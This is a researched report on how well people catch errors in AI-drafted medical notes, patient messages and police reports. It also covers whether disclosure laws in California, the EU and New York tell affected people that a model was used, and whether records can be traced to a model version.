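Somebody usually signs off on AI drafts, but in the two experiments that best measured what reviewers catch, clinicians missed between about half and three-quarters of the errors. Vendors, ministries and police forces all answer worries about AI errors by saying that a person checks every draft before it becomes a record.

### Four errors in eighteen drafts

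In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary-care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, for a stomach bug.

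Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. Only five noticed the error in the reply about the child. One doctor caught all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one. Afterwards, 15 of the 20 said the drafts were safe to use, though at least 14 of those 15 had approved a reply with an error in it.

Doctors may be more careful when a real patient will read the reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. The experiment doesn't show how many of these errors the doctors would have made themselves, since a doctor writing from scratch can also overlook a blood clot. A doctor who reviews a scribe's note was at the visit, which should make some errors easier to catch.

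### Automation bias

*Automation bias*, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

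The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Part of each gap is probably because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, but wrong suggestions also misled them, and experience reduced that effect without removing it.

A more reliable product can make people less careful. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors they studied may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. The ACLU argues the same about police reports, writing that AI output is "unreliable just infrequently enough to lull people into complacency". If a scribe makes a serious error in one note out of 20, a doctor who reads all 20 carefully will find no serious error in 19 of them.

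Careful reading also takes time. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical records, reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At 20 notes a day, that is an hour and a half. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than they would writing their own. Thorough checking can therefore use up the time the clinic bought the product to save.

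Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported an average verification rate of 70 percent, which implies that nearly a third of AI-drafted content got no line-by-line review. Clinicians with more trust in the tools checked less completely, while those who had seen errors checked more. Some may have sensibly skimmed passages that rarely contain errors, but the survey cannot distinguish them from clinicians who had stopped checking.

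### Are omissions harder to catch?

Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion paper to their census of AI scribes. *For the record* argues that omissions should be the hardest errors to spot, because nothing in the note points to them. The experiment used only four errors, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

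Reviewers may also leave an omission alone because they agree with it. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in an audit of 50 AI drafts. When six doctors wrote notes on the same cases by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft, so many doctors probably don't consider these details worth recording. One draft also described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed the passage, and the least experienced left it in. This was only one error, but it suggests that doctors can be good at catching an invented procedure.

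Human review seems to work much better on garbled text. *For the record* cites evidence that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, far better than Biro's result. Reviewers probably find errors more easily when garbled sentences show them where to look than when the text is fluent and reads as if someone had already checked it. But the tasks and reviewers also differed, and *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias.

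### When the draft changes the reviewer's memory

A reviewer without the recording has to compare the draft with memory, and reading the draft can change that memory. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues studied this in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026). Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident, then read further material a day later, when the researchers tested the effect of an AI-generated police report. The researchers found that errors in such a report can distort people's memory and perception of the incident.

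*Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract by the same team, reports that two safeguards gave partial protection against these effects. One was actively reviewing the report.

An officer who signs a Draft One report confirms that it matches their memory, but reading the draft may already have distorted that memory. Officers' memories should be harder to distort than those of people who only read about an incident, because officers lived through it. Officers could reduce the risk by noting the main facts before they open the draft.

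### Edits in live use

Software can record how much people edit a model's output. In the University of California, Davis trial, the scribe's vendor supplied this measurement for 960 notes. Taylor and colleagues report that physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words and left 143 notes (14.9 percent) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent.

A draft may go unedited because it is correct or because nobody read it. The physicians reported no problems in about two-thirds of the drafts they rated, a much larger share than they left unedited. They therefore seem to have edited many drafts that had no errors, presumably for style, so an edit does not show that anyone looked for mistakes. The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how carefully anyone checked for errors. Correcting a dose in a 300-word note changes about 0.3 percent of the words, while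 rephrasing the opening paragraph might change 10 percent.

A clinic that keeps its recordings could find out more by checking a sample of unedited notes against them. These notes should contain far fewer errors than drafts in general if doctors read them carefully before leaving them unedited, and about as many if nobody read them.

Taylor and colleagues suggest an easier check, which is to track changes in the share of notes that doctors leave unedited or edit heavily. A rise in unedited notes could mean that doctors have become careless or that the software has improved, so it is only a reason to investigate. Police forces that use Draft One can't make the same check if they don't save its drafts.

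### Signatures, test errors and links to the audio

Some review aids make errors easier to find, but an *attestation*, a signed statement that the person has reviewed the draft, mainly records that they claim to have done so. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended making attestations compulsory for AI scribes. Signing one establishes who is responsible and may persuade some doctors to read more carefully, but nobody seems to have shown that it helps them catch more errors. Most of the doctors in Biro's study could have signed one in good faith, because they believed the drafts were safe.

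The gaps in Draft One's drafts make officers engage "somewhat" with the narrative, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. But the gaps draw attention to what is missing, and a false statement is more likely to appear in the finished sentences around them.

Plausible planted errors, such as a changed dose, could be more useful than Axon's squirrels because they would measure how well people check. If a clinic planted 40 in a year and a doctor caught 12, it would know that the doctor catches about 30 percent of such errors. The software would have to remove every missed error before the note entered the record, and a failure could harm a patient. Few police forces could run such a test alone, since about three-quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

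A scribe can also link each sentence of a note to the matching moment in the recording. A doctor who doubts an allergy could hear the patient's words within seconds. The links should help doctors catch hallucinations, but an omission has no sentence to link from, and the doctor must be suspicious enough to click. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether these links help doctors find more errors.

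The closest evidence concerns software that marks suspicious passages. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to flag statements in a medical summary that seemed unsupported, and sentences in the source that seemed important but missing from the summary. Clinicians with the source in front of them found 50.4 percent of omissions without the flags and 60.3 percent with them, and the flags did not slow them down.

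The researchers also give a higher figure, 79.0 percent, which appears to include omissions that the software flagged but the clinicians did not report themselves. The lower figure better measures what people catch. The test covered only 75 reviews, so the improvement needs confirmation.

For a typical consultation, the software marked about 15 sentences of the transcript, or 29 percent. For one hospital's discharge summaries, it marked two-thirds of the source text, which is so much that a clinician might as well read all of it.

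### A second model as checker

Vendors and buyers also use language models alone to check notes, which is much cheaper than paying doctors to do it. To test this, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes. Each pair had one note they had checked against the transcript and another with a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and something added or changed in the other 202.

Eight versions of a checker based on a GPT model scored the flawed note lower 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was an addition or change, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when it was an omission, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

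In real use, a checker sees one note and has no correct copy to compare it with. The two versions of the checker that caught the most omissions flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with an omission, but also 32 percent of the correct notes.

Omissions are harder to detect because a model can compare an invented allergy with the transcript, but an omitted allergy leaves nothing in the note to compare. Changing the instructions helped only a little. The researchers' company was using a checker that was instructed not to treat omissions as errors, and deleting that instruction did not improve detection. Telling the checker to report omissions raised detection to 25.6 percent, but the checker also flagged 12.1 percent of correct notes.

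It worked better to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contained each one. The model no longer has to answer the open question of whether anything is missing. It can look for a particular fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. Fox and colleagues tested two ways of doing this:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged | Cost per note |
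|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps, with a verdict on each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| One prompt, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The more expensive method identifies the missing fact, so a doctor knows what to check, while the cheaper one gives only a score. Both nearly always failed when the fact was missing from its main place but still appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the more expensive method flagged none and the cheaper one flagged four.

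The settings did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes. The cheaper method flagged 85.1 percent of the notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2 percent of those in which the census had found no error. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, it flagged 32.2 percent of the first group and 5.2 percent of the second. In the census, Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4 percent of notes, or about three of a clinic's 20 daily notes. At the adjusted rates, the method would flag about two notes a day, one with an omission and one without, and miss the other two omissions.

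The basic checkers ran on low-compute settings that did not let them reason. Allowing one of them to reason raised its score on omissions from 57 to 67 percent, so stronger models would probably do better than these results suggest. But reasoning also helped it detect additions and changes, and the gap between those and omissions did not close. Like other tools that work from the transcript, these checkers cannot detect a misheard word.

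The best automated methods caught omissions at roughly the same rate as the doctors in Biro's study, so a model could add to human review but not replace it. If a doctor caught 30 percent of omissions, a model caught 32 percent, and their misses were independent, together they would catch about half (1 − 0.70 × 0.68 = 52 percent). The gain would be smaller if the doctor checked less carefully because a model was also checking.

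### Readers who do not know about the model

Doctors who use an AI scribe can learn where it tends to fail and check those parts more carefully, but people who read the note later cannot do this if they don't know that a model drafted it. To them, the note looks like a colleague's own words, and the signature suggests that someone has already checked it.

Reviewers are unlikely to detect AI use by reading closely, since even experienced police supervisors could not tell which reports involved AI. An emergency doctor who knew that an AI scribe had recorded an aspirin allergy could ask the patient about it before withholding the drug, but one who didn't know would probably ask only if they routinely confirmed every allergy in the record.

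## Have disclosure rules told people that a model was used?

Disclosure rules have informed some people, but nobody has shown that they reliably inform the people who depend on a model's output. *Disclosure* means telling an affected person or institution that someone used a model. Some of the most important rules exempt output that a person has reviewed or passed on, and this exemption covers most of the medical letters that contain hidden errors. Among the laws in force in December 2026, California's law on police reports looks the most useful to someone who reads a report later, because it also requires police to keep the model's first draft.

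To judge a disclosure rule, it helps to ask whether the notice reaches the person who needs it, whether it comes in time, and whether that person can act on it. The answers depend on who the person is. A patient who hears about an AI scribe at the start of an appointment can ask the doctor to turn it off. A specialist who reads the resulting letter a month later wasn't there to hear the notice, so would need one in the letter.

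### Telling patients at the start of an appointment

The English guidance times disclosure well. NHS England tells patients that a professional who uses a scribe "should tell you at the beginning of the session", and that they can ask for it not to be used. Clinics may also tell patients about scribes through posters, waiting-area screens or newsletters.

Healthwatch's *AI in NHS care* describes mixed messages from family doctors and hospitals about AI scribes. Some say they won't seek consent before each consultation, while others say they will always inform patients in time to opt out. A clinic could do both, since it can tell patients about a scribe without asking their permission. But patients who hear different messages may not realize they can refuse.

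The best-known figure on whether patients know comes from a Healthwatch England poll. Nearly 90 percent of the 2,795 respondents with a recent appointment were not aware of an AI scribe being used, though Healthwatch England notes that the professionals may not have been using one. YouGov ran the poll from April 16 to 27, 2026, with a nationally representative sample of 4,039 adults.

Because of this caveat, the poll cannot show whether clinics follow the guidance. Suppose only one patient in 20 had an appointment with a scribe, and all of them were told. Then 95 percent of patients would be unaware of a scribe even though every clinic had followed the guidance. If instead half of patients had an appointment with a scribe and only 10 percent of all patients knew about it, at least four in five of those whose appointment used a scribe would not have known.

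A clinic could find out much more cheaply than a polling company, because it knows which appointments involved a scribe and could ask those patients on their way out whether anyone had told them about it.

Some of the stories Healthwatch England collected show that a notice can fail to inform people. One patient learned that the practice's website explained how to opt out, but nobody had mentioned this in the appointment. The patient would not have told the doctor some things if they had known. Another person's father was told about the technology but thought he would be talking to a second doctor.

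In Healthwatch England's survey, 81 percent of respondents wanted professionals to tell them about a scribe and ask for consent. Another 11 percent did not want to be asked every time but wanted to be able to opt out. The group recommends telling patients when they book, which seems sensible because it is easier to refuse on a booking form than in front of a doctor who has already switched the scribe on.

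### A record of consent that a patient disputes

A patient's record may not prove that a clinic disclosed its use of an AI scribe, because the scribe may have written the record. In *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, de Marco (2025) reports that Jose Saucedo read the notes from a July 2025 appointment at a San Diego clinic and discovered that a scribe called Abridge had recorded it. His proposed class action alleges that nobody told patients about the recordings, and that Abridge automatically added statements to their charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented".

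Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, by the suit's estimate. According to the complaint, the clinic apologized to Saucedo and acknowledged the recording. Sharp would not comment on the case to de Marco. TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* reports that a similar suit followed in April 2026 against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other Californian health systems that use Abridge.

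These are allegations, and the complaint does not establish how the sentence got into the notes. The software could have added a standard phrase to every note, or a language model could have made the sentence up. Either way, a false consent statement would be worse than none, because an auditor who searched the records would conclude that the clinic was telling every patient. The clinicians who approved such notes would also have missed an error about their own actions.

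The clinic reportedly told Saucedo that the audio could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. The recording might have shown whether anyone asked for his consent, unless that happened before the recording started.

### California's exemption for reviewed messages

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services Bill (AB 3030)*, California has required a notice on some AI-written medical messages since January 1, 2025. The law, California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. A letter or email must have a prominent disclaimer at the beginning. A voice message must have one at the start and the end, and an online chat must display it throughout. The provider must also tell patients how to contact a human.

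This would do well on all three questions if it applied to most messages. But the requirements do not apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Legislators added this exemption by amendment that summer (Medical Board of California, 2024).

The exemption has a reasonable purpose. A doctor who has checked a message is responsible for it, and patients might take good advice less seriously if it came with a warning. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have someone read the messages. But the law does not define how carefully that person must read them. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, doctors often left faulty drafts unchanged. A Californian clinic could presumably have sent those replies without a disclaimer.

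Metnick, a health care lawyer, mentions concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advises clinics to make sure that review does not become a formality. The concern seems justified, because a patient who gets a message without a disclaimer cannot tell whether a doctor wrote it, carefully corrected it or just clicked "send".

The law also covers only communications to patients. It does not require anyone to tell the next doctor that an AI scribe wrote a note in the medical record, whether or not anyone reviewed the note.

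Texas passed two laws in 2025 that require health care providers to tell patients about AI, but neither fits AI scribes well. Senate Bill 1188 applies to practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations, so it probably doesn't cover a scribe that only writes up the conversation. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act requires notice by the day treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. But its disclosure section covers systems intended to interact with consumers, and a scribe listens without replying. If a court read the act broadly, patients in Texas would have a stronger right to be told than patients in California, but there would still be no guarantee that a later reader of the note would know AI was used.

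### Police reports and the first draft

California's Senate Bill 524 took effect on January 1, 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 524* requires every police agency to have a policy on reports written with AI. These reports must name each AI program used and prominently state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true.

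The notice is in the report itself, so the people who most need it, prosecutors, defense lawyers and judges, see it when they read the officer's account. But an officer would use the same vague sentence whether a model wrote the entire narrative or a single paragraph. In the Arizona drunk-driving case, a similarly general disclosure left the court commissioner unable to judge what the AI had contributed.

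The California law deals with this by requiring the agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It defines the first draft as the initial version "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The agency must also keep a record of who used the AI and which video and audio recordings went into the report. A lawyer who obtains these records can compare the draft with the final report to see what the officer changed, and compare both with the recordings.

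Under the law, the defense does not receive these materials automatically, so a lawyer has to ask for them. The law also states that a draft is not the officer's statement. This protects officers, because a lawyer could not simply treat a sentence the model invented as something the officer had claimed.

When the governor signed the bill, Draft One did not keep its drafts. EFF pointed out that unless Axon changed the product, departments would have to save the drafts themselves or stop using it. Axon added an option to save first drafts after the law passed, possibly because of it, but an agency that forgets to turn the option on will lose the drafts.

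The law's definition of AI also leaves a gap. It describes systems that write reports from body-worn or vehicle cameras, or from an officer's dictation. The law firm page *SB 524* notes that the law does not cover every use of AI. An officer who types a few facts into ChatGPT and asks for a narrative is using neither a camera recording nor dictation, so the officer arguably would not have to disclose it. This kind of use also leaves no trace in a police vendor's logs.

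All agencies need a policy, even those that don't use AI, which is partly why the City of San Diego (2025) issued its police order. The number of agencies with policies would therefore be a poor measure of how many reports carry the statement. A better test would be to check how many reports on the vendor's list of those involving AI disclose it. Such lists exist, and Axon exported one for police in Colorado. No clinic or court can check as easily who received a notice.

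### Europe's Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, contains its widest disclosure duties. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), they took effect on August 2, 2026, and companies that break them can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law was written mainly to cover chatbots and deepfakes, and many hidden models fall outside at least one of its duties.

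The duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI does not apply to transcription tools. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, give these tools as an example of systems that do not interact directly with people. The guidelines also exclude cases in which a person passes on the output, as when a customer service agent uses AI to help write replies. This exclusion also seems to cover a doctor who sends a patient a letter drafted by an AI scribe, and is much like California's exemption for reviewed messages.

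A second duty is more likely to cover scribes. Companies that provide AI systems must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. The guidelines exempt systems that only extract and organize data without summarizing it, which implies that summaries are covered. They also exempt technical output that stays inside a company, but medical letters are meant to be sent outside the clinic.

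People learn nothing from a mark that only software can read until they run the software. Article 50 requires that people be informed by the time they are first exposed to the content. For these marks, the Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when a person willing to verify where the content came from opens a detection tool. This would help a journalist who doubts a photo. A skin specialist who has no reason to suspect that a model was used for a colleague's letter would never open the tool, yet on the Commission's reading the notice would still be on time.

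Providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to start marking their output. It is too early to know how many met the deadline.

Police use is largely exempt. A system does not need to mark its output if the law authorizes it for detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes, and the authorization does not have to name the system. Article 50 would therefore probably not require a mark on reports that a European police force writes with a tool like Draft One. The Commission adds that national rules on evidence still apply, so a court could require disclosure where the AI Act does not.

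Article 50 is stronger on models that observe people. An organization that uses AI to recognize emotions, or to sort people into categories from their faces or bodies, must inform everyone exposed to it. In Europe, this duty would have applied to the operator of the vending machine at the University of Waterloo if the machine had estimated customers' age and gender, but not if it had only detected that someone was standing there.

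The European Union has also postponed other rules that will require organizations to tell people when a high-risk AI system is used to make or support decisions about them. Goodwin reports that a law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027, for areas such as employment and law enforcement, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices.

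### When does sharpening a photo need a label?

The marking duty does not apply when AI assists with standard editing, or does not substantially change the input or its meaning. In its announcement, the European Commission gives the easy example of correcting spelling and grammar. Without an exemption like this, almost every photo and email would need a mark.

The exemption is harder to apply to pictures. PhotoWorkout's *The EU’s Final AI-Label Rules Are Here*, a guide for photographers, interprets it as covering standard noise reduction, sharpening, color correction and cropping. A draft of the guidelines, described by the law firm Covington, treated noise reduction as standard editing but required marks for removing objects, altering faces or turning black-and-white pictures into color.

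This is a workable way to sort the tools in a photo program, but how much an operation matters depends on the picture. Sharpening a blurred leaf is harmless, while sharpening a blurred number plate can make it look like another car's plate. A phone maker that labels sharpening by the type of operation could not tell these two cases apart.

YouTube described its changes to Shorts as unblurring, denoising and improving clarity, which sound very close to the edits on the exempt list. Google's generative zoom is harder to fit into the exemption because it openly adds detail. One could argue either way about Samsung's moon photos, because the phone both sharpens the picture and adds craters.

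According to Covington, the draft required AI translations to be marked, but the law firm Stephenson Harwood lists them among the exceptions in the final version. This change was a significant loss for asylum applicants, whose cases may depend on how one sentence was translated.

California amended its AI Transparency Act in 2025 to cover makers of *capture devices*, such as cameras, phones and voice recorders. For devices first produced for sale in the state from January 1, 2028, makers will have to give each file hidden information about the maker, the device and the time of the recording, where technically feasible, and let the user control it. Nobody has benefited from this rule yet, and even when it applies, it won't necessarily reveal that a model in a phone redrew part of a number plate. The hidden information will identify the phone that took the picture, which could help someone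 trace the original file.

### What happened in New York

The most thorough study of whether organizations give such notices is about hiring. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen applicants with certain automated tools to have the tools audited every year for race and gender bias. Employers must also publish the audits and tell job seekers that they use the tools.

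For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 students to look for these audits and notices as a job seeker would. In the fall of 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

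These findings do not show that more than 90 percent of employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool. Others may have emailed the notice to people after they applied, and the students would not have seen it because they did not apply. Most importantly, the law applies only if the tool's output counts for more than any other factor or can overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

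The researchers call this situation *null compliance*. When a notice is missing, nobody outside the company can tell whether the company broke the law or had nothing to disclose. The same is true under California's AB 3030, where a message without a disclaimer may have been written by a person, written by a model and reviewed by a person, or sent illegally. For the same reason, the Healthwatch England poll cannot measure whether clinics follow the guidance.

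Employers that did publish a notice or an audit often put it where few applicants would look. Some documents were in a website's footer and others on a FAQ page, often mixed in with privacy policies and diversity statements. On average, the students clicked through 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit. When they thought they might have found an audit, they were right only 31 percent of the time.

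Applicants who found a notice could not do much with it. The law lets them ask for an alternative process but does not generally require employers to offer one, so they might have to accept the tool or not apply. Only three of the notices mentioned what kinds of data the employer collected and used. However, one company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, an effect of the law that applicants would not have seen.

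Enforcement depended on complaints, and the researchers knew of none when they published the study. This is a basic problem with the law's design, because people can't complain about a tool they don't know about, and the notice was supposed to tell them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing flawed handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. Seventy-five percent of the auditors' test calls were misrouted.

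### Does knowing about a model help?

Even a notice that reaches someone may not be enough for them to catch a model's errors. The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were told that the suggested ratings came from an AI product, but wrong suggestions still misled them, including the most experienced. The experiment did not test what they would have done if they hadn't been told, so it doesn't show that the label was useless.

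There is much less evidence on people who read a record later, though a notice should matter most to them. A hospital could give doctors simulated records with planted errors, label half of them as written by an AI scribe, and test whether the label makes doctors more likely to ask the patient about a recorded allergy.

Disclosure can also change how much patients trust AI scribes. In Healthwatch England's poll, 63 percent of people said that an explanation of how their data would be used would make them more comfortable with scribes, and 58 percent said the same about an explanation of the technology and its role in their care. But these people were predicting their own feelings, and a reminder of the microphone can make patients less comfortable. In the same report, one patient who knew about the scribe felt "listened to and watched" and became self-conscious. Patients who feel this way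 may leave out something important. It should therefore be easy to turn the scribe off for part of the appointment, as Healthwatch England recommends for sensitive topics.

Research on other kinds of notices, reviewed in *Null Compliance*, found that disclosure and consent policies help only some people in some circumstances and can backfire. In one experiment, statements promising equal opportunity reduced applications from minority job seekers. In other research, such statements encouraged minority applicants to reveal information that then led employers to discriminate against them. Honest disclosure can also harm the person making it, as it did the Arizona trooper.

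### Will people stop reading the notices?

Critics of disclosure could argue that notices will become less useful as models spread. If one medical letter in 20 has an AI label, readers know to take more care with that letter, but if 19 in 20 have one, the label no longer helps them decide which letters to read carefully, and most people will learn to skip it. The European Commission warns of this effect, which it calls "banner blindness", and *Null Compliance* cites an estimate that reading companies' privacy policies would take a person hundreds of hours a year.

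A general notice such as "Services on this website use AI" gives readers no information about the particular page they are reading, and the Commission rightly considers it insufficient. The Commission also rejects notices that appear only in the terms and conditions.

The argument is weaker against notices that differ between documents. If a letter stated that the allergy list came from an AI scribe and that the doctor had not confirmed it with the patient, an emergency doctor would learn something useful, even if every other letter in the hospital also involved AI. These notices take more work to write, and a busy clinic might let the software fill them in, which could produce more statements like the disputed consent in Saucedo's notes.

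Notices to patients would still be useful even if every doctor used an AI scribe, because a patient who wanted to talk about domestic abuse would need to know that they could have it turned off.

Keeping evidence may serve later readers better than displaying more warnings. A judge doesn't need to read the saved first draft of a police report in the many cases where nobody disputes the officer's account. If a defendant denies saying something quoted in the report, the defendant's lawyer can ask for the draft and the recording and find out where the quote came from.

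## Can anyone find out which model made or changed a record?

A hospital usually can't find out which version of a model wrote a particular medical note. The vendor may know, but most transparency rules and standards cover products, not the individual notes or pictures they produce. The main exception is Content Credentials, a system that attaches a history to an image file, though many files lose that history when people share them. A notice that AI was used doesn't help identify the model, because its wording stays the same when the model changes.

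### What tracing needs

Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier from any of the three AI scribes in their census. The products update continuously, so two notes from the same scribe may come from different models. The researchers collected 121 of the notes in June 2026 and the rest in August. If the August notes had been much worse, the researchers could not have shown whether an update caused the decline.

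They kept much better records of the models they used to look for errors. For their stricter reviewer, they published the model's name, reasoning level, limit of 6,000 tokens per answer and temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. They also fixed the seeds, the numbers the software uses to generate those chance choices.

A *provenance record* is information kept with a file or note about which tools made or changed it. For a scribe's note, it would need the name and version of both the speech-to-text model and the language model, since a vendor can replace either alone. It would also need the date, a link to the particular note, and the settings, including the vendor's instructions to the language model. Those instructions can matter as much as the model itself, as they did for the reviewing models in the census.

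Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors who each write 20 notes a day with an AI scribe. The vendor installs an update without telling anyone, and the scribe starts replacing the correct drug with a similar-sounding one in one note out of 200. Six weeks later, another update unintentionally fixes the fault. In those 30 working days, the scribe has drafted 60,000 notes, 300 of them with the wrong drug.

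In December, a pharmacist notices one of the errors. If every note has a version number, the hospital can pick out the 60,000 notes and compare their drug lists with the pharmacy's records. Otherwise, any of the year's 500,000 notes could be affected, and checking them at a minute each would take about 8,300 hours instead of 1,000. The date of the update would narrow the search, but only if the vendor disclosed it and all the doctors received the update at the same time.

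Outsiders can sometimes infer that a model has changed by running old recordings through it again, as *Careless Whisper* did. A clinic that has deleted its audio cannot do this.

Vendors can track which records involve their AI tools. Axon keeps a list of police reports that involve Draft One, and a scribe vendor could keep a similar list that also includes the model version.

### Ingredient lists for AI

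A *software bill of materials* is a list of the components in a program. When researchers find a security flaw in a component, companies can search their lists to see which of their programs contain that component. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries published guidance extending the idea to AI. They recommend listing each model's name, version, producer and latest update, along with information about its training and known weaknesses (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026).

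The list should also name any earlier model that the new one is based on. A clinic in India could then find out whether its scribe is based on a model built on speech from richer countries, even if the scribe has a local brand.

Another recommended entry is a *hash*, a short code that software calculates from the model's file. Changing a single number in the model produces a different hash, which would reveal an update even if the vendor kept the old version number. But only someone with the file can calculate the hash. If the scribe runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital has to trust the hash the vendor supplies.

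Under the guidance, the author of the list marks a model's version as unknown if the producer doesn't give one. A list for one of the scribes in the census could therefore follow the guidance and still be useless for tracing which model made or changed a record.

The G7 guidance is voluntary, although Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that it could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act. In July 2026, a larger group of agencies updated the 2021 general guidance on software ingredient lists. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, the new version covers AI software and software that runs as an online service, and vendors should produce a list and buyers should request one. Both documents are recent, and nobody seems to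 have published figures on how many AI products come with such a list.

Even a complete list describes only the product, so to trace a note to a model, the hospital would have to keep every edition of the list and know which one applied when the scribe wrote the note.

### What suppliers must tell companies in Europe

A scribe company that builds on another company's model needs information from that supplier before it can pass any on to a hospital. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of *general-purpose* AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to document them for the companies that build on them, including their capabilities, limitations and release dates. This duty does not entitle the hospital that buys the finished scribe to the same documents.

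Many of the models that cause the errors described above are also exempt. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the main signs of a general-purpose model are training that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and the ability to generate language, or turn text into images or video. But models that do only one narrow job don't count. Freshfields, a law firm, gives speech transcription and image upscaling as examples. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* adds models that reconstruct missing parts of an image, and explains that the exclusion applies even above the training threshold.

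The exclusion makes sense for a law aimed at models that companies can adapt to many uses, but it leaves a gap for medical notes. A scribe company may get documentation for the language model that drafts the note but not for the speech-to-text model that turned "two hours" into "two days".

The Commission adds that providers of free, open-source models may be exempt from some of these duties. Whisper could fall outside these duties on both grounds, but this matters less than it would for a closed model because Whisper's files are public. A company that builds on Whisper can check exactly which version it has, though a hospital still has to ask the company.

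### The American rule for health-record software

A US rule gives hospitals more direct information, but it is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal certification program for health-record software. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to provide 31 pieces of information about that tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists release and revision dates among the items that decision-support tools already had to disclose under earlier rules.

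On October 26, 2026, ONC finalized a rule removing these requirements, effective December 28. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that vendors will also no longer have to keep the descriptions up to date or manage the tools' risks as a condition of certification. The government estimates that the whole rule, which removes 14 of the program's 60 criteria, will save $1.55 billion.

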